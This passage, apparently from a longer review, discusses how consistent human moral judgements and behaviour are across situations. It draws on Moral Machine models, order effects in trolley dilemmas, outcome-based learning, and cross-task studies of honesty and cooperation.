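The direction of the change was predictable, but its size was harder to foresee. About 69% of respondents never let more members of a group die when the group was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated respondents who reacted only to the numbers. The ratio of α to 1−α, which compares the weights of the two groups, was about 1.6 in the baseline frame. It fell to about 1 when the civilians supported the war and rose to 4 when the soldiers had volunteered. A researcher who knew the first effect and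 expected the second to mirror it would have predicted a ratio of only about 2.5.

Guzmán and colleagues infer that people construct a temporary rightness function for each situation. The data are equally compatible with a permanent function that also includes consent as a feature. Either way, researchers need choices that vary consent to learn how much it matters. These weights describe average answers and need not describe any single respondent, because a mix of people who always spare the civilians and people who always sacrifice them would also average out to a compromise.

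### Estimating one person's weights from eight choices

Few people will answer enough questions for a researcher to estimate their weights from their answers alone. Kim and colleagues faced this problem with the Moral Machine website. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people, but a typical session has only 13 scenarios.

Their model describes each outcome by 24 numbers. Twenty of them count the survivors of each kind, such as old men or female doctors, and the rest record circumstances such as how many pedestrians are crossing on a red light. A fixed table then converts the 24 numbers into 18 abstract features. Each visitor has a weight for every feature, and the model applies the logistic rule to the weighted sums.

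The next step is to use information from other people, by assuming that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, follow a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average. The model estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together by Bayesian inference, which starts with provisional beliefs and revises them using the data. Statisticians call such a model hierarchical because it has several levels, with individuals inside groups.

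A simplified case with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the average weight on saving a child in some group is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between people. One visitor's few answers suggest a weight of 3, but with an error variance of 0.75. The model combines the two:

estimate = (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 1.5

The visitor's own answers get only a quarter of the influence because they are noisy. If further answers still suggested 3 but reduced the error variance to 0.05, the estimate would rise to about 2.7. The model also estimates which weights go together. If people in a group who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a visitor's choices about infants will change the model's estimate for pregnant women, even if the visitor has never judged a scenario that includes a pregnant woman.

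Kim and colleagues tested the model on visitors' first 13 decisions, using eight to estimate the weights and the other five to check the predictions. They compared it with three simpler models: one with a shared weight for each character, one with shared weights for the abstract features, and one with separate weights for each person but no group. The full model's predictions kept improving as the group grew from 4 people to 128. The model without groups could not improve because it did not use other people's answers to estimate a person's weights. In a separate sample of Americans, visitors took longest to decide on scenarios where the full model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%, which suggests that the model could identify the choices people find hard.

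All of these predictions were from one set of traffic dilemmas to another with the same characters. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the weights in other moral contexts, for example by checking whether the value someone places on youth in traffic dilemmas also predicts their choices about patients.

Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) came closer to such a test in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, using values estimated in one task to predict choices in another. American students had rated the worth of people such as nuns, soldiers and thieves against a chimpanzee, set at 1,000 points. The researchers used these ratings to predict whom British and Chinese students would save when choosing between two people or groups. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option has the higher value until the evidence reaches a threshold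 for acting or for doing nothing.

The American ratings accounted for about 90% of the variation in average choices and response times in both countries. For the Chinese students, the figure was only 32% unless the model also started them closer to the threshold for doing nothing. The values thus carried over to another country, but the Chinese students were less ready to act.

This evidence is about averages, though. The theory also assumes that everyone has roughly the same values, so that differences between answers are mostly noise. The firm disagreements in the kidney experiment contradict that assumption for at least some choices. The ratings and the dilemmas also came from different people, so they cannot show how well one person's weights transfer from one domain to another.

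### Do the features simply add up?

In a simple weighted sum, each feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Some philosophers reject this account of moral reasons altogether, but experiments can still test whether it describes how people judge.

Agrawal and colleagues tested it on about 15 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. A model that only added up the values of the characters predicted 71.9% of decisions. Adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%. They then trained a neural network, a flexible program that can learn almost any pattern from enough data, which predicted 76.8%. Since the network had the same information about each dilemma, its higher accuracy suggested that the effects of the features did not simply add together.

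To find out where, they looked for dilemmas in which the simple model disagreed with the network rather than with the raw data, because the raw data can mislead even when samples are large. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% made such a choice. The network had learned from the similar cases, so its prediction did not follow the misleading result.

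The researchers added features to the simple model until it too reached 76.8%, then tested three of the patterns in new experiments with about 2,000 people. One pattern was that people usually favour humans over animals by more than the values of the characters imply, but not when the human is a criminal. When the alternative was a dog, people saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man.

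Another comparison directly tests whether people add up the values of individuals. Suppose a car must hit either a girl or an old woman. If values add, putting an adult woman on each side should leave people's choices unchanged. This prediction held when the girl's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, the extra adult made people less willing to save that side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules by themselves but not a group that includes an adult. In the new experiments, the pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons where they expected it.

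The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for the person respondents valued more, such as an athlete rather than a large man, they treated that person as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. If it was heading for the person they valued less, they treated that person almost like an illegal crosser. The weight they gave to legality therefore depended on which person was in the car's path.

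These interactions improved predictions by barely more than one percentage point, so adding up weights is a good approximation of the public's decisions in traffic dilemmas. The interactions matter much more in particular cases, such as dilemmas with criminals. Because all the models used one set of weights for everyone, their accuracy does not show how well addition describes any individual. People disagree, so even predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right only about 80% of the time.

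Addition works less well for the number of lives, since it would make five people worth five times as much as one. The square roots in the war dilemma already suggest that a group's value grows more slowly than its size. Cohen and Ahn found the same in 2016, when they asked people to estimate the personal value of individuals, groups and objects, then used the estimates to predict choices between them. Engelmann and Waldmann note in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* that the number of people or things had only a relatively small effect on the estimates.

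Engelmann and Waldmann had 432 people read about an action that helps 1, 5, 20 or 100 people, animals or plants but kills 10 others as a side effect. In half of the stories the action saves the beneficiaries from death, and in the other half it only improves their condition. When the action saved lives, people thought it less justified for saving one than for saving 20 or 100, but they did not reliably distinguish between 5, 20 and 100, even though saving 5 and killing 10 costs lives overall. Whether the action saved the beneficiaries or only improved their condition explained about four times as much of the variation in the ratings as the number of beneficiaries did. A weight per person is therefore not enough to explain the ratings. Engelmann and Waldmann propose that people compare the state each person would be in with and without the action, and their second experiment gave this model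 some initial support.

How much people value saving a life also depends on how many others are in danger. In Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues' *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, people judged an intervention that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls such valuations deeply incoherent, since a life that people would protect vigorously on its own loses its value in a large tragedy. These valuations complicate the GARP test, which assumes that 2 million surviving civilians are worth the same whether 2 or 4 million were in danger. A respondent who cares about the proportion that survives could fail the test while following a consistent rule.

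Other results that count against adding up lives are compatible with adding up features. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, found that people do not accept sacrifices that save only as many lives as they take. The imaginary Ana's weights account for this. If she could kill one person to save one, the lives would cancel out but her penalty of 1 for killing would remain, so her chance of acting would be only 27%. They also found that people regard maximising welfare as acceptable in some circumstances but not required. A single advantage score could account for that too, if people set a higher threshold for "required" than for "acceptable".

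A researcher can usually make a weighted sum fit a person's choices by adding a feature such as "crosses illegally with an adult" or by replacing a number with its square root. But each change adds something to estimate, and a feature so specific to traffic has no obvious counterpart in a hospital. Without such a change, asking more questions will not help. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who decide by a short series of yes-or-no rules, and fitted linear weights to their choices. Even when an algorithm selected the most informative questions, it could at best find the closest set of weights, which still made many wrong predictions.

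## Does judging one case change the judgment of the next?

When researchers fit weights to a series of choices, they assume that each answer reflects the person's preferences and not the question that came before. This assumption can fail badly in the trolley cases. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, had 172 people rate the switch and footbridge cases in random order, with three lives at stake instead of five. The scale ran from 1 (the person should certainly not act) to 6 (the person certainly should).

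| | Average when rated first | Average when rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | 2.40 | 2.45 |

People who had just judged the footbridge case approved much less of the switch, with their average rating falling from clear approval to the midpoint of the scale. Judging the switch first hardly changed the rating of the push.

A wish to be consistent cannot explain this pattern by itself. Approving of killing one person to save three at the switch seems to give someone as much reason to then approve of the push as condemning the push gives them to then condemn the switch.

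### Two causal paths or one

Wiegmann and Waldmann begin their explanation with the causal structure of the cases. In the switch case, the decision leads to the rescue and the death along separate paths. If the trolley stopped after the turn but before it reached the one person, the three would still live. A reader can therefore focus on either saving the three or killing the one, and leave the other in the background. In the footbridge case, the death is a step on the way to the rescue, so a reader can think about the killing without the rescue but cannot trace how the rescue happens without thinking about the killing.

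On this theory, the first case draws readers' attention to one path, and they look for the same path in the second. Their judgment of the second case changes if they can pick out that path on its own there and if people normally judge the two cases differently. The footbridge case draws attention to the killing, which readers can also pick out in the switch case, but the switch case normally draws attention to the rescue, which they cannot pick out in the footbridge case.

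To test the theory, the researchers reversed the footbridge case so that the rescue leads to the death. Someone can push three people off the track, but the train will then run on and kill a fourth person further along. Most people approve of the push. Judging this case first raised the average rating for the switch case from 4.28 to 4.69, although the rise was significant only on a one-sided test.

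Pairing the mirror case with the footbridge case is more informative. Both involve pushing people and look very similar, but their average ratings were more than two points apart. Neither case affected the other's rating. If the footbridge case simply left people with a bad feeling that carried over to the next case, it should have lowered the mirror case's rating too.

In another experiment, people described the acts on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). The switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after the footbridge, so the earlier case changed how people saw the act as well as whether they approved of it.

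The effect also occurs between cases with different surface features. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote pairs of cases about a burning house, a shark attack and poisonous fumes. In the shark case with separate paths, a bystander can make a noise that sends the shark towards a lone swimmer. In the shark case with a single path, the bystander can shoot a man on the pier so that he falls in and the shark eats him. Approval of the cases with separate paths fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when a case with a single path came first, and the drop did not reliably depend on whether the two cases came from the same story.

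To test whether moderate opinions are simply easier to shift than extreme ones, the researchers raised the number of people saved to 1,000. This brought the average for the footbridge close to the midpoint (3.08) and pushed the average for the switch further from it (4.94), so the footbridge should have shifted more if that explanation were right. But the switch still fell to 3.66 when it came second, while the footbridge rose only to 3.37, a change too small to be reliable.

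### Do philosophers resist the effect?

Professional philosophers know these cases well, and many have published views about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 academics who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

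Throwing the switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, but in a sample this large even that change was statistically significant. The trapdoor case moved from 4.8 to 4.3, about half as far as the switch. The push and trapdoor shifts are hard to reconcile with the theory of causal paths, which predicts none because the victim's death is the means of rescue in both cases. Judgments of the switch do shift more than the others, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

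The order also changed how many people treated the two cases alike. When the switch came first, 24% gave it and the push the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. For the trapdoor and the switch, the corresponding shares were 46% and 70%. A researcher who used only one order would get a very different impression of how many people see a moral difference between the cases, depending on which order they used.

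The philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. Participants who were familiar with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or reported a stable prior opinion were no less affected. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when the order changed, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. There were only 99 specialists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, later work has confirmed that order affects moral philosophers as much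 as other people.

The ratings allow a milder interpretation. A philosopher may firmly believe that throwing the switch is permissible but be unsure how good or bad to call it. On a seven-point scale from good to bad, that uncertainty would look like a change of mind.

The order of cases may affect people's ratings more than it affects which principles they endorse. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming someone as a side effect. About 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study, the shares were 59% and 62%, so the earlier result was not reproduced.

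### When the second judgment moves away from the first

Courts often follow earlier decisions, so if the first case to reach a court influences how judges see the second, an accident of timing could affect the law for years. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,023 people, nearly all of them without legal training.

In the first study, a hospital patient wants to end his life there so that two other people can receive his organs, and he and the hospital ask a court whether this would be lawful. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of participants who saw this case first would have granted the application, compared with 39% of those who had already seen a version in which the patient had depression. Judgments of the depression case changed less with order, and most participants refused the application whether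 they saw it first or second. The switch and footbridge cases show a similar pattern.

The second study, which produced a new result, used two versions of a story about three starving sailors adrift in a lifeboat. In one, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill and eat the sleeping apprentice. In the other, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. People were more lenient about the lottery, but judging it first made them harsher towards the sailors who killed the apprentice. On average, they rated those sailors' defence as less reasonable (36 rather than 52 on a scale from 0 to 100). Convictions rose from 71% to 82%, which was not quite a reliable difference, but in a repeat of the experiment they rose from 71% to 92%.

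A wish for consistency and the theory of causal paths both imply that the second judgment should move towards the first, so neither predicts this result. Troop and Lagnado considered whether the lottery case makes people notice that the sailors had a fairer way to choose. Yet convictions hardly changed when a prosecutor pointed this out, and a vivid account of a real shipwreck where the crew drew lots did not have the expected effect either. People may need to decide the lottery case themselves for it to affect their next judgment.

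Most participants in the second study (61%) said that the first case had not influenced them, so asking people whether they were influenced is a poor way to find out. The studies also cannot show whether a judge's experience protects against the effect, although the results for philosophers suggest that it may not.

Even when two questions are about the same event, answering one can change the answer to the other. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018) asked how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved, using everyday harms such as falls and food poisoning. The order of the questions changed the answers about punishment but not those about wrongness.

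### One counterexample and a general belief

Judging a case can also change people's general moral beliefs. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the belief that in matters of life and death, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people say they agree with this, but most also think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five.

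In the first experiment, one group judged a series of stories that ended with the transplant case, while a control group judged other stories. Everyone then rated several statements, including the one about saving the most lives, on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer. The transplant group agreed less with that statement than the control group. About six hours later, 67 of the original 195 participants returned, and the difference was still there, though a little smaller (0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.79).

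People might have lowered their first rating to avoid looking inconsistent and then stuck to it. The second experiment therefore included groups who did not see the statement until the later session. Those who had judged the transplant case that morning still agreed with the statement less than the control group did. A randomly chosen person from the control group would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the transplant group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

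Horne and colleagues conclude that people noticed a conflict between their verdict and their principle and revised the principle without prompting. However, the groups in the key comparison had only 26 and 27 members, and more than two thirds of the original participants had not come back. The researchers also accept that some people may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". For them, the transplant case would have clarified what the sentence implies without changing their values. Either way, agreement with a general principle depends partly on which cases a person has recently considered.

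### Learning from how things turn out

Participants in the experiments above never found out what happened after a decision. In life, people often see the outcomes of their decisions and may learn from them. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 2,328 people.

Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in turn, such as whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals and whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each, a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. Cost–benefit reasoning here means roughly comparing how many people each option would help or harm, and how likely it is to do so. After choosing, the participant read what happened next. For a random half of the participants, the cost–benefit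 option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed.

In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last in the group where that option succeeded. In the group where following rules succeeded, the share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Ratings of how morally right the acts were also tended to shift, but by less, and not reliably in every experiment.

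Suppose a participant pushes a man into danger to save others, and it turns out well. The participant might learn that stepping in leads to good outcomes, which is a lesson about the act, or that weighing costs and benefits leads to good outcomes, which is a lesson about the strategy. If the next dilemma is whether to quit a job, and the moral rule favours quitting, the lesson about the act will make the participant more inclined to quit, while the lesson about the strategy will make them more inclined to stay. To tell the two kinds of learning apart, the researchers mixed the dilemmas so that "yes" was sometimes the cost–benefit answer and sometimes the rule answer.

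They did so with computer models of learning. In one family of models, a strategy has a value that changes after each outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (how good the decision now seems − old value)

In the other model, the person estimates how likely each strategy is to lead to a good outcome. Someone who starts with no expectation either way and sees three cost–benefit decisions all turn out well might raise their estimate for that strategy from 50% to 80%. Replacing the two strategies with "act" and "don't act" turns both models into models of learning about acts.

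In the three experiments that used the models, strategy learning best fit at least 85% of participants when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% to 42% when following rules succeeded. When rules succeeded, learning about acts fit most participants better. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies everywhere, whereas there are many moral rules, and different dilemmas involved different ones. A participant who learned that honesty leads to good outcomes would have had little chance to apply that lesson. Neither kind of model describes such a person well, so some participants who seemed to be learning about acts may have been learning about particular rules.

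The distinction matters for predictive transfer because a lesson about a strategy can apply to almost any situation, while a lesson about one kind of act doesn't apply where a different act is called for. After the dilemmas, participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed scored higher on the instrumental-harm part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale than those who had seen rules succeed, by 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, participants also divided £200 between a charity promoting trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development and a charity supporting conventional medical research. The group that had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the first charity, compared with £86.73 in the other group.

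These effects appeared among people whose choices showed strategy learning. In the third experiment, the effect on donations was clear among strategy learners but too small to detect on average across all 834 participants.

In the fourth experiment, Maier and colleagues moved the attitude scales and the donations to a separate study, which took place about two hours later on average and which participants believed other researchers were running. As planned in advance, they looked for the effect only among strategy learners, and found it on both the scales and the donations. This makes it unlikely that people were giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

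Looking only at strategy learners may bias the comparison, because the researchers identified these learners by their choices after the random assignment. People who readily took to cost–benefit reasoning when it succeeded may have been more sympathetic to it from the start than people who readily took to rules, which would widen the gap between the groups. Averages over all participants avoid this problem. They support an effect on attitudes in each of the first three experiments, but the evidence for an effect on donations is much weaker.

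Nobody knows how long the effects last beyond a few hours. In the experiments, one strategy always worked and the other always failed, a much clearer signal than people usually get in everyday life. Still, Maier and colleagues doubt that the scales measure stable traits, since reading 13 short stories was enough to change the scores.

### Learning a rule with no moral content

People also pick up rules that have no basis in any moral theory. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* by Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), kidnappers hold two groups of hostages, and the participant can save one group. Pictures showed each group as a die face, with small figures of people inside the spots. In the first experiment, both groups always had the same number of people, but one die had fewer spots with more people in each.

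For 30 rounds, participants chose a group and learned whether their choice was "correct". The correct choice was the die with fewer, fuller spots for some participants and the die with more spots for others. Participants in both conditions learned their rule well and kept following it for another 20 rounds without feedback. Control participants, who never received feedback, mildly preferred the die with more spots.

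In the second experiment, one group of hostages could be larger than the other. People still followed the learned rule when it favoured the larger group, but when it favoured the smaller group, they preferred to save more people. Kusev and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct their moral preferences as they go along. But the participants may only have learned which answers the experimenter would call correct, and given those answers when nothing of moral importance was at stake. On that interpretation, they already preferred to save more lives and used the learned rule only to choose between groups of equal size.

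### What this means for measuring consistency

A simple calculation shows how far carry-over can inflate a correlation. Suppose two dilemmas measure completely unrelated preferences, and people differ equally in both. Suppose also that everyone's second answer moves a fraction *k* of the way from their own view towards their first answer. The correlation between the two answers will be:

correlation = k / √(k² + (1−k)²)

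If *k* is one fifth, the correlation is 0.24 even though the true correlation is zero. Presenting dilemmas in a series can therefore create some of the consistency measured in people's judgments.

Not every carry-over effect does this. If judging the footbridge lowered everyone's rating of the switch by the same amount, the mean would shift but the correlation would stay the same. The share of people who rate the two cases alike could still rise, because the averages would be closer together. The averages from the trolley experiments are compatible with either kind of effect. In the lifeboat cases, where the second judgment moved away from the first, carry-over may make people look less consistent than they are.

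Some of the consistency results in earlier sections, including those of Helzer and colleagues and of Guzmán and colleagues, come from long series of questions. Someone who settled on a trade-off in the first few versions of the war dilemma and then stuck to it would easily pass the GARP test. Their choices would reveal a genuine ranking, but they might not have had that ranking before the session.

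Randomising the order of the cases cannot remove carry-over from each person's answers, but it lets researchers compare how strongly answers to the two cases correlate in each order. Since judgments of the switch case change much more easily than judgments of the footbridge case, a higher correlation when the footbridge comes first would suggest that carry-over causes part of the correlation.

Putting unrelated questions between the cases does not reliably prevent the effect, since Horne and colleagues did this and still found one six hours later. A gap of a week or more might let the effect fade, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people also change their answers over a week for no apparent reason, which lowers the correlation. Asking the questions in one session will therefore often overstate how consistent people are, while using separate sessions will often understate it.

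## Does moral behaviour carry over from one situation to another?

People give up nothing by answering a dilemma, but being honest or generous often means giving up money, time or pride. The classic evidence on whether people behave consistently when something is at stake comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), for which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Pupils marked their own tests with an answer key in front of them, attempted puzzles that were nearly impossible to solve with their eyes shut as required, reported their own scores in athletic contests, and handled coins they could have pocketed. The children thought nobody would find out, but the researchers had ways of checking.

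According to *Moral Character* (2025), a review of psychological research, a child's honesty in one of these situations correlated with the same child's honesty in another at only about 0.20. If half of the children cheat in each of two situations, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest in the first. Predictions of the second based on the first would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

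In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that such results were typical. Apart from intelligence and related abilities, he found little evidence that people behave consistently across different kinds of situation. He noted that scores on personality questionnaires rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. He disputed the idea that people with a broad trait such as honesty show it wherever it is relevant, though he did not deny that people often behave the same way when the same situation recurs.

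### Predicting an average and predicting an act

Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measure. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. Correlations between single days were usually low but rose steeply when he compared averages over many days.

A little arithmetic shows why aggregation has this effect. Suppose that people vary equally in every act and that any two acts correlate at *r*. Each act then has two parts: a general disposition, which accounts for a share *r* of the variation between people, and everything else about the occasion, which accounts for the remaining 1 − *r*. Averaging *n* acts leaves the disposition untouched but divides the variation from everything else by *n*. It follows that:

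correlation between two averages of n acts = r / (r + (1−r)/n)

correlation between an average of n acts and one new act = r / √(r + (1−r)/n)

If *r* is 0.20, as it was for the schoolchildren, the formulas give these results:

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of as many acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
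| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Epstein was right that averages are predictable, but Mischel's doubts about predicting single acts still hold. However many acts go into the average, its correlation with one new act cannot exceed √*r*, which is 0.45 here. Even a complete record of people's past honesty would account for only a fifth of the variation in what they do next. A long record can tell a firm a lot about which of two clerks will make more false expense claims over a career, but much less about whether one of them will pad this month's claim.

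The formulas treat everything outside the general disposition as noise, though some of it may be regular. A child who always copies answers but never touches the coins is predictable, and averaging the two behaviours would hide the pattern. Hartshorne and May found that children behaved much more consistently across tests of the same kind than across tests of different kinds. Past acts in structurally similar situations should therefore predict a new act better than the same number of acts from across a person's life.

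### Cooperation in games

Economists measure generosity and cooperation with games played for real money. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The rules differ, but in all three games a person can give up money to benefit others.

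Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had Americans play several such games online and found that those who paid to help others in one game tended to do so in the rest. They called this tendency the cooperative phenotype (a phenotype is an observable characteristic of an organism). It did not include a willingness to punish selfish players.

Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same tendency among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. They found it, but most of the correlations were no higher than those for the schoolchildren. Among the Norwegians, who came from a panel designed to represent the whole population, giving in the dictator game correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the public good. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlated at 0.13 with those contributions and at 0.05 with giving,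 the latter too low to distinguish from zero. Giving and contributing correlated at 0.31 in the American sample but only 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria.

The Norwegians played again about four months later. Those who had given nothing in either of the first two games now cooperated at an average rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given everything. The groups kept their order, but the two extreme groups had moved much closer to the middle, as one would expect if many of their members had given nothing or everything partly by chance.

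Reigstad and colleagues also gave each person a stability score, which was 1 minus the difference between the person's average decisions on the two occasions, with every decision on a scale from 0 to 1. About 71% scored above 0.67. However, even two strangers' decisions might often look stable by this measure, because the overall average was close to a half, and someone who gives half of the money the first time cannot score below 0.5 whatever they do the second time.

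A smaller experiment allows a direct comparison between repeating one decision and moving to another. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) turned economic games into everyday stories. In one story, for example, a participant decided whether to trust a market seller with some goods, and in another, two cyclists ahead of the pack decided whether to take a turn in the wind. Each of the 176 participants made ten decisions three times, once with an anonymous partner and twice after watching a short silent video of a partner.

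Seven of the decisions tended to go together, including giving, trusting, repaying trust and doing a fair share of the work. Punishment and willingness to take risks were not part of this group, much as in the American experiment. The main dimension extracted from the decisions explained about a quarter of the variation, so most of what people did in one story was specific to that story. People were far more consistent when they made the same decision again with a different partner. Agreement among their three answers, measured on a scale similar to a correlation, ranged from 0.52 for repaying trust to 0.82 for giving. Some of that agreement may be carry-over from earlier answers, because people gave all three in the same experiment.

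Correlations between games also do not show what the games have in common. McAuliffe et al. (2018) ask whether a single trait explains the different kinds of cooperation. A person might share money in several games out of concern for others, or because all the games involve windfall money and anonymous strangers. Only concern for others would give us much reason to expect the same person to help a neighbour with their shopping.

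### Lies that nobody can trace

People hide their cheating, so researchers often use tasks in which they cannot identify any individual lie. VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again* describes a game in which participants write down a number from one to eight, see a random number on a screen and report whether the two match. An honest group should report a match an eighth of the time. If 30% report a match, about 20% of the group must have been willing to claim one whatever the screen showed, since an eighth of the other 80% accounts for the remaining 10%.

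The same reasoning can show whether people lie consistently. Suppose the group plays twice and 30% report a match each time. About 21% of people will report two matches if the same fifth of the group lies both times, but only 9% will if lying the first time is unrelated to lying the second. Even if the same people lie both times, the correlation between the two reports will be just 0.58, because honest people sometimes win by luck. The correlation between such reports therefore understates how consistently people lie.

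In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical model to estimate consistency in tasks like this. They applied it to 1,916 people, whom they tested three times, up to three years apart. Between occasions, they changed the task, the size of the reward and its kind (money or escape from tedious work). They found strong consistency across contexts in most cases. People who described themselves as fair and sincere also lied less.

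In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann says her results differ from those of earlier research because of the situations chosen. Her team's situations all had the same structure, in which participants could gain by making a false report that nobody could trace, whereas earlier researchers had compared very different temptations. She urges caution in generalising from one situation to another. Her results and Hartshorne and May's are compatible if most people's honesty depends heavily on features such as the risk of exposure and what the lie is about.

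An experiment with more varied tasks fits this interpretation. In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) had 63 students, most of them in sports science, report how well they did at spotting differences between pictures, throwing balls into a bucket and holding a chin-up. Half of the picture pairs were identical, and hidden cameras recorded the throws and chin-ups, so the researchers could tell who had cheated and by how much. Eight students never cheated, 28 cheated in one task, 17 in two and 10 in all three.

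Leisge and colleagues conclude that dishonesty was fairly stable across the tasks, but these counts are close to what chance would produce. People cheated on about 49% of occasions. If everyone had that chance of cheating in every task, regardless of what they did in the others, we would expect about 9 people never to cheat, 24 to cheat once, 23 twice and 7 three times. The published counts by task add up to somewhat more cheating than the counts by person, but using the higher figure does not make people look any more consistent. The conclusion rests on a test that failed to show more than slight variation within individuals, and that failure does not establish that they were stable.

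How much people cheated was more consistent across tasks than whether they cheated at all. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 24% of the variation in how much they overstated their results, which would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.24 between tasks. That is close to the figure for the schoolchildren a century ago. Some of the inconsistency must also come from the crude division into cheats and non-cheats, since a single miscounted throw or an extra second on the chin-up bar counted as dishonest.

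Cheating might also follow from a more general attitude to rules. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, gave 65 people 30 balls each to place in either of two buckets on a screen. The yellow bucket paid ten cents a ball and the blue one five, but participants read that "the rule is to put the balls in the blue bucket". Although nobody explained or enforced the rule, people put an average of 22 balls in the blue bucket. About a week later, they rolled a die six times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers.

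The more closely people had followed the pointless rule, the lower the numbers they reported (a correlation of −0.29). Luck with the dice must have weakened this correlation, but with a sample of 65, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.50. The result suggests that some predictive transfer can occur between tasks that look quite different, as long as both offer money for breaking a rule that nobody enforces.

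Gross and De Dreu then put people in pairs who earned money only if they both reported the same die roll. In an earlier experiment with this game, pairs reported matching rolls 82% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from honest pairs. In Gross and De Dreu's experiment, pairs with at least one committed rule-follower colluded less than other pairs. Working in pairs could therefore increase cheating overall without erasing the differences between individuals.

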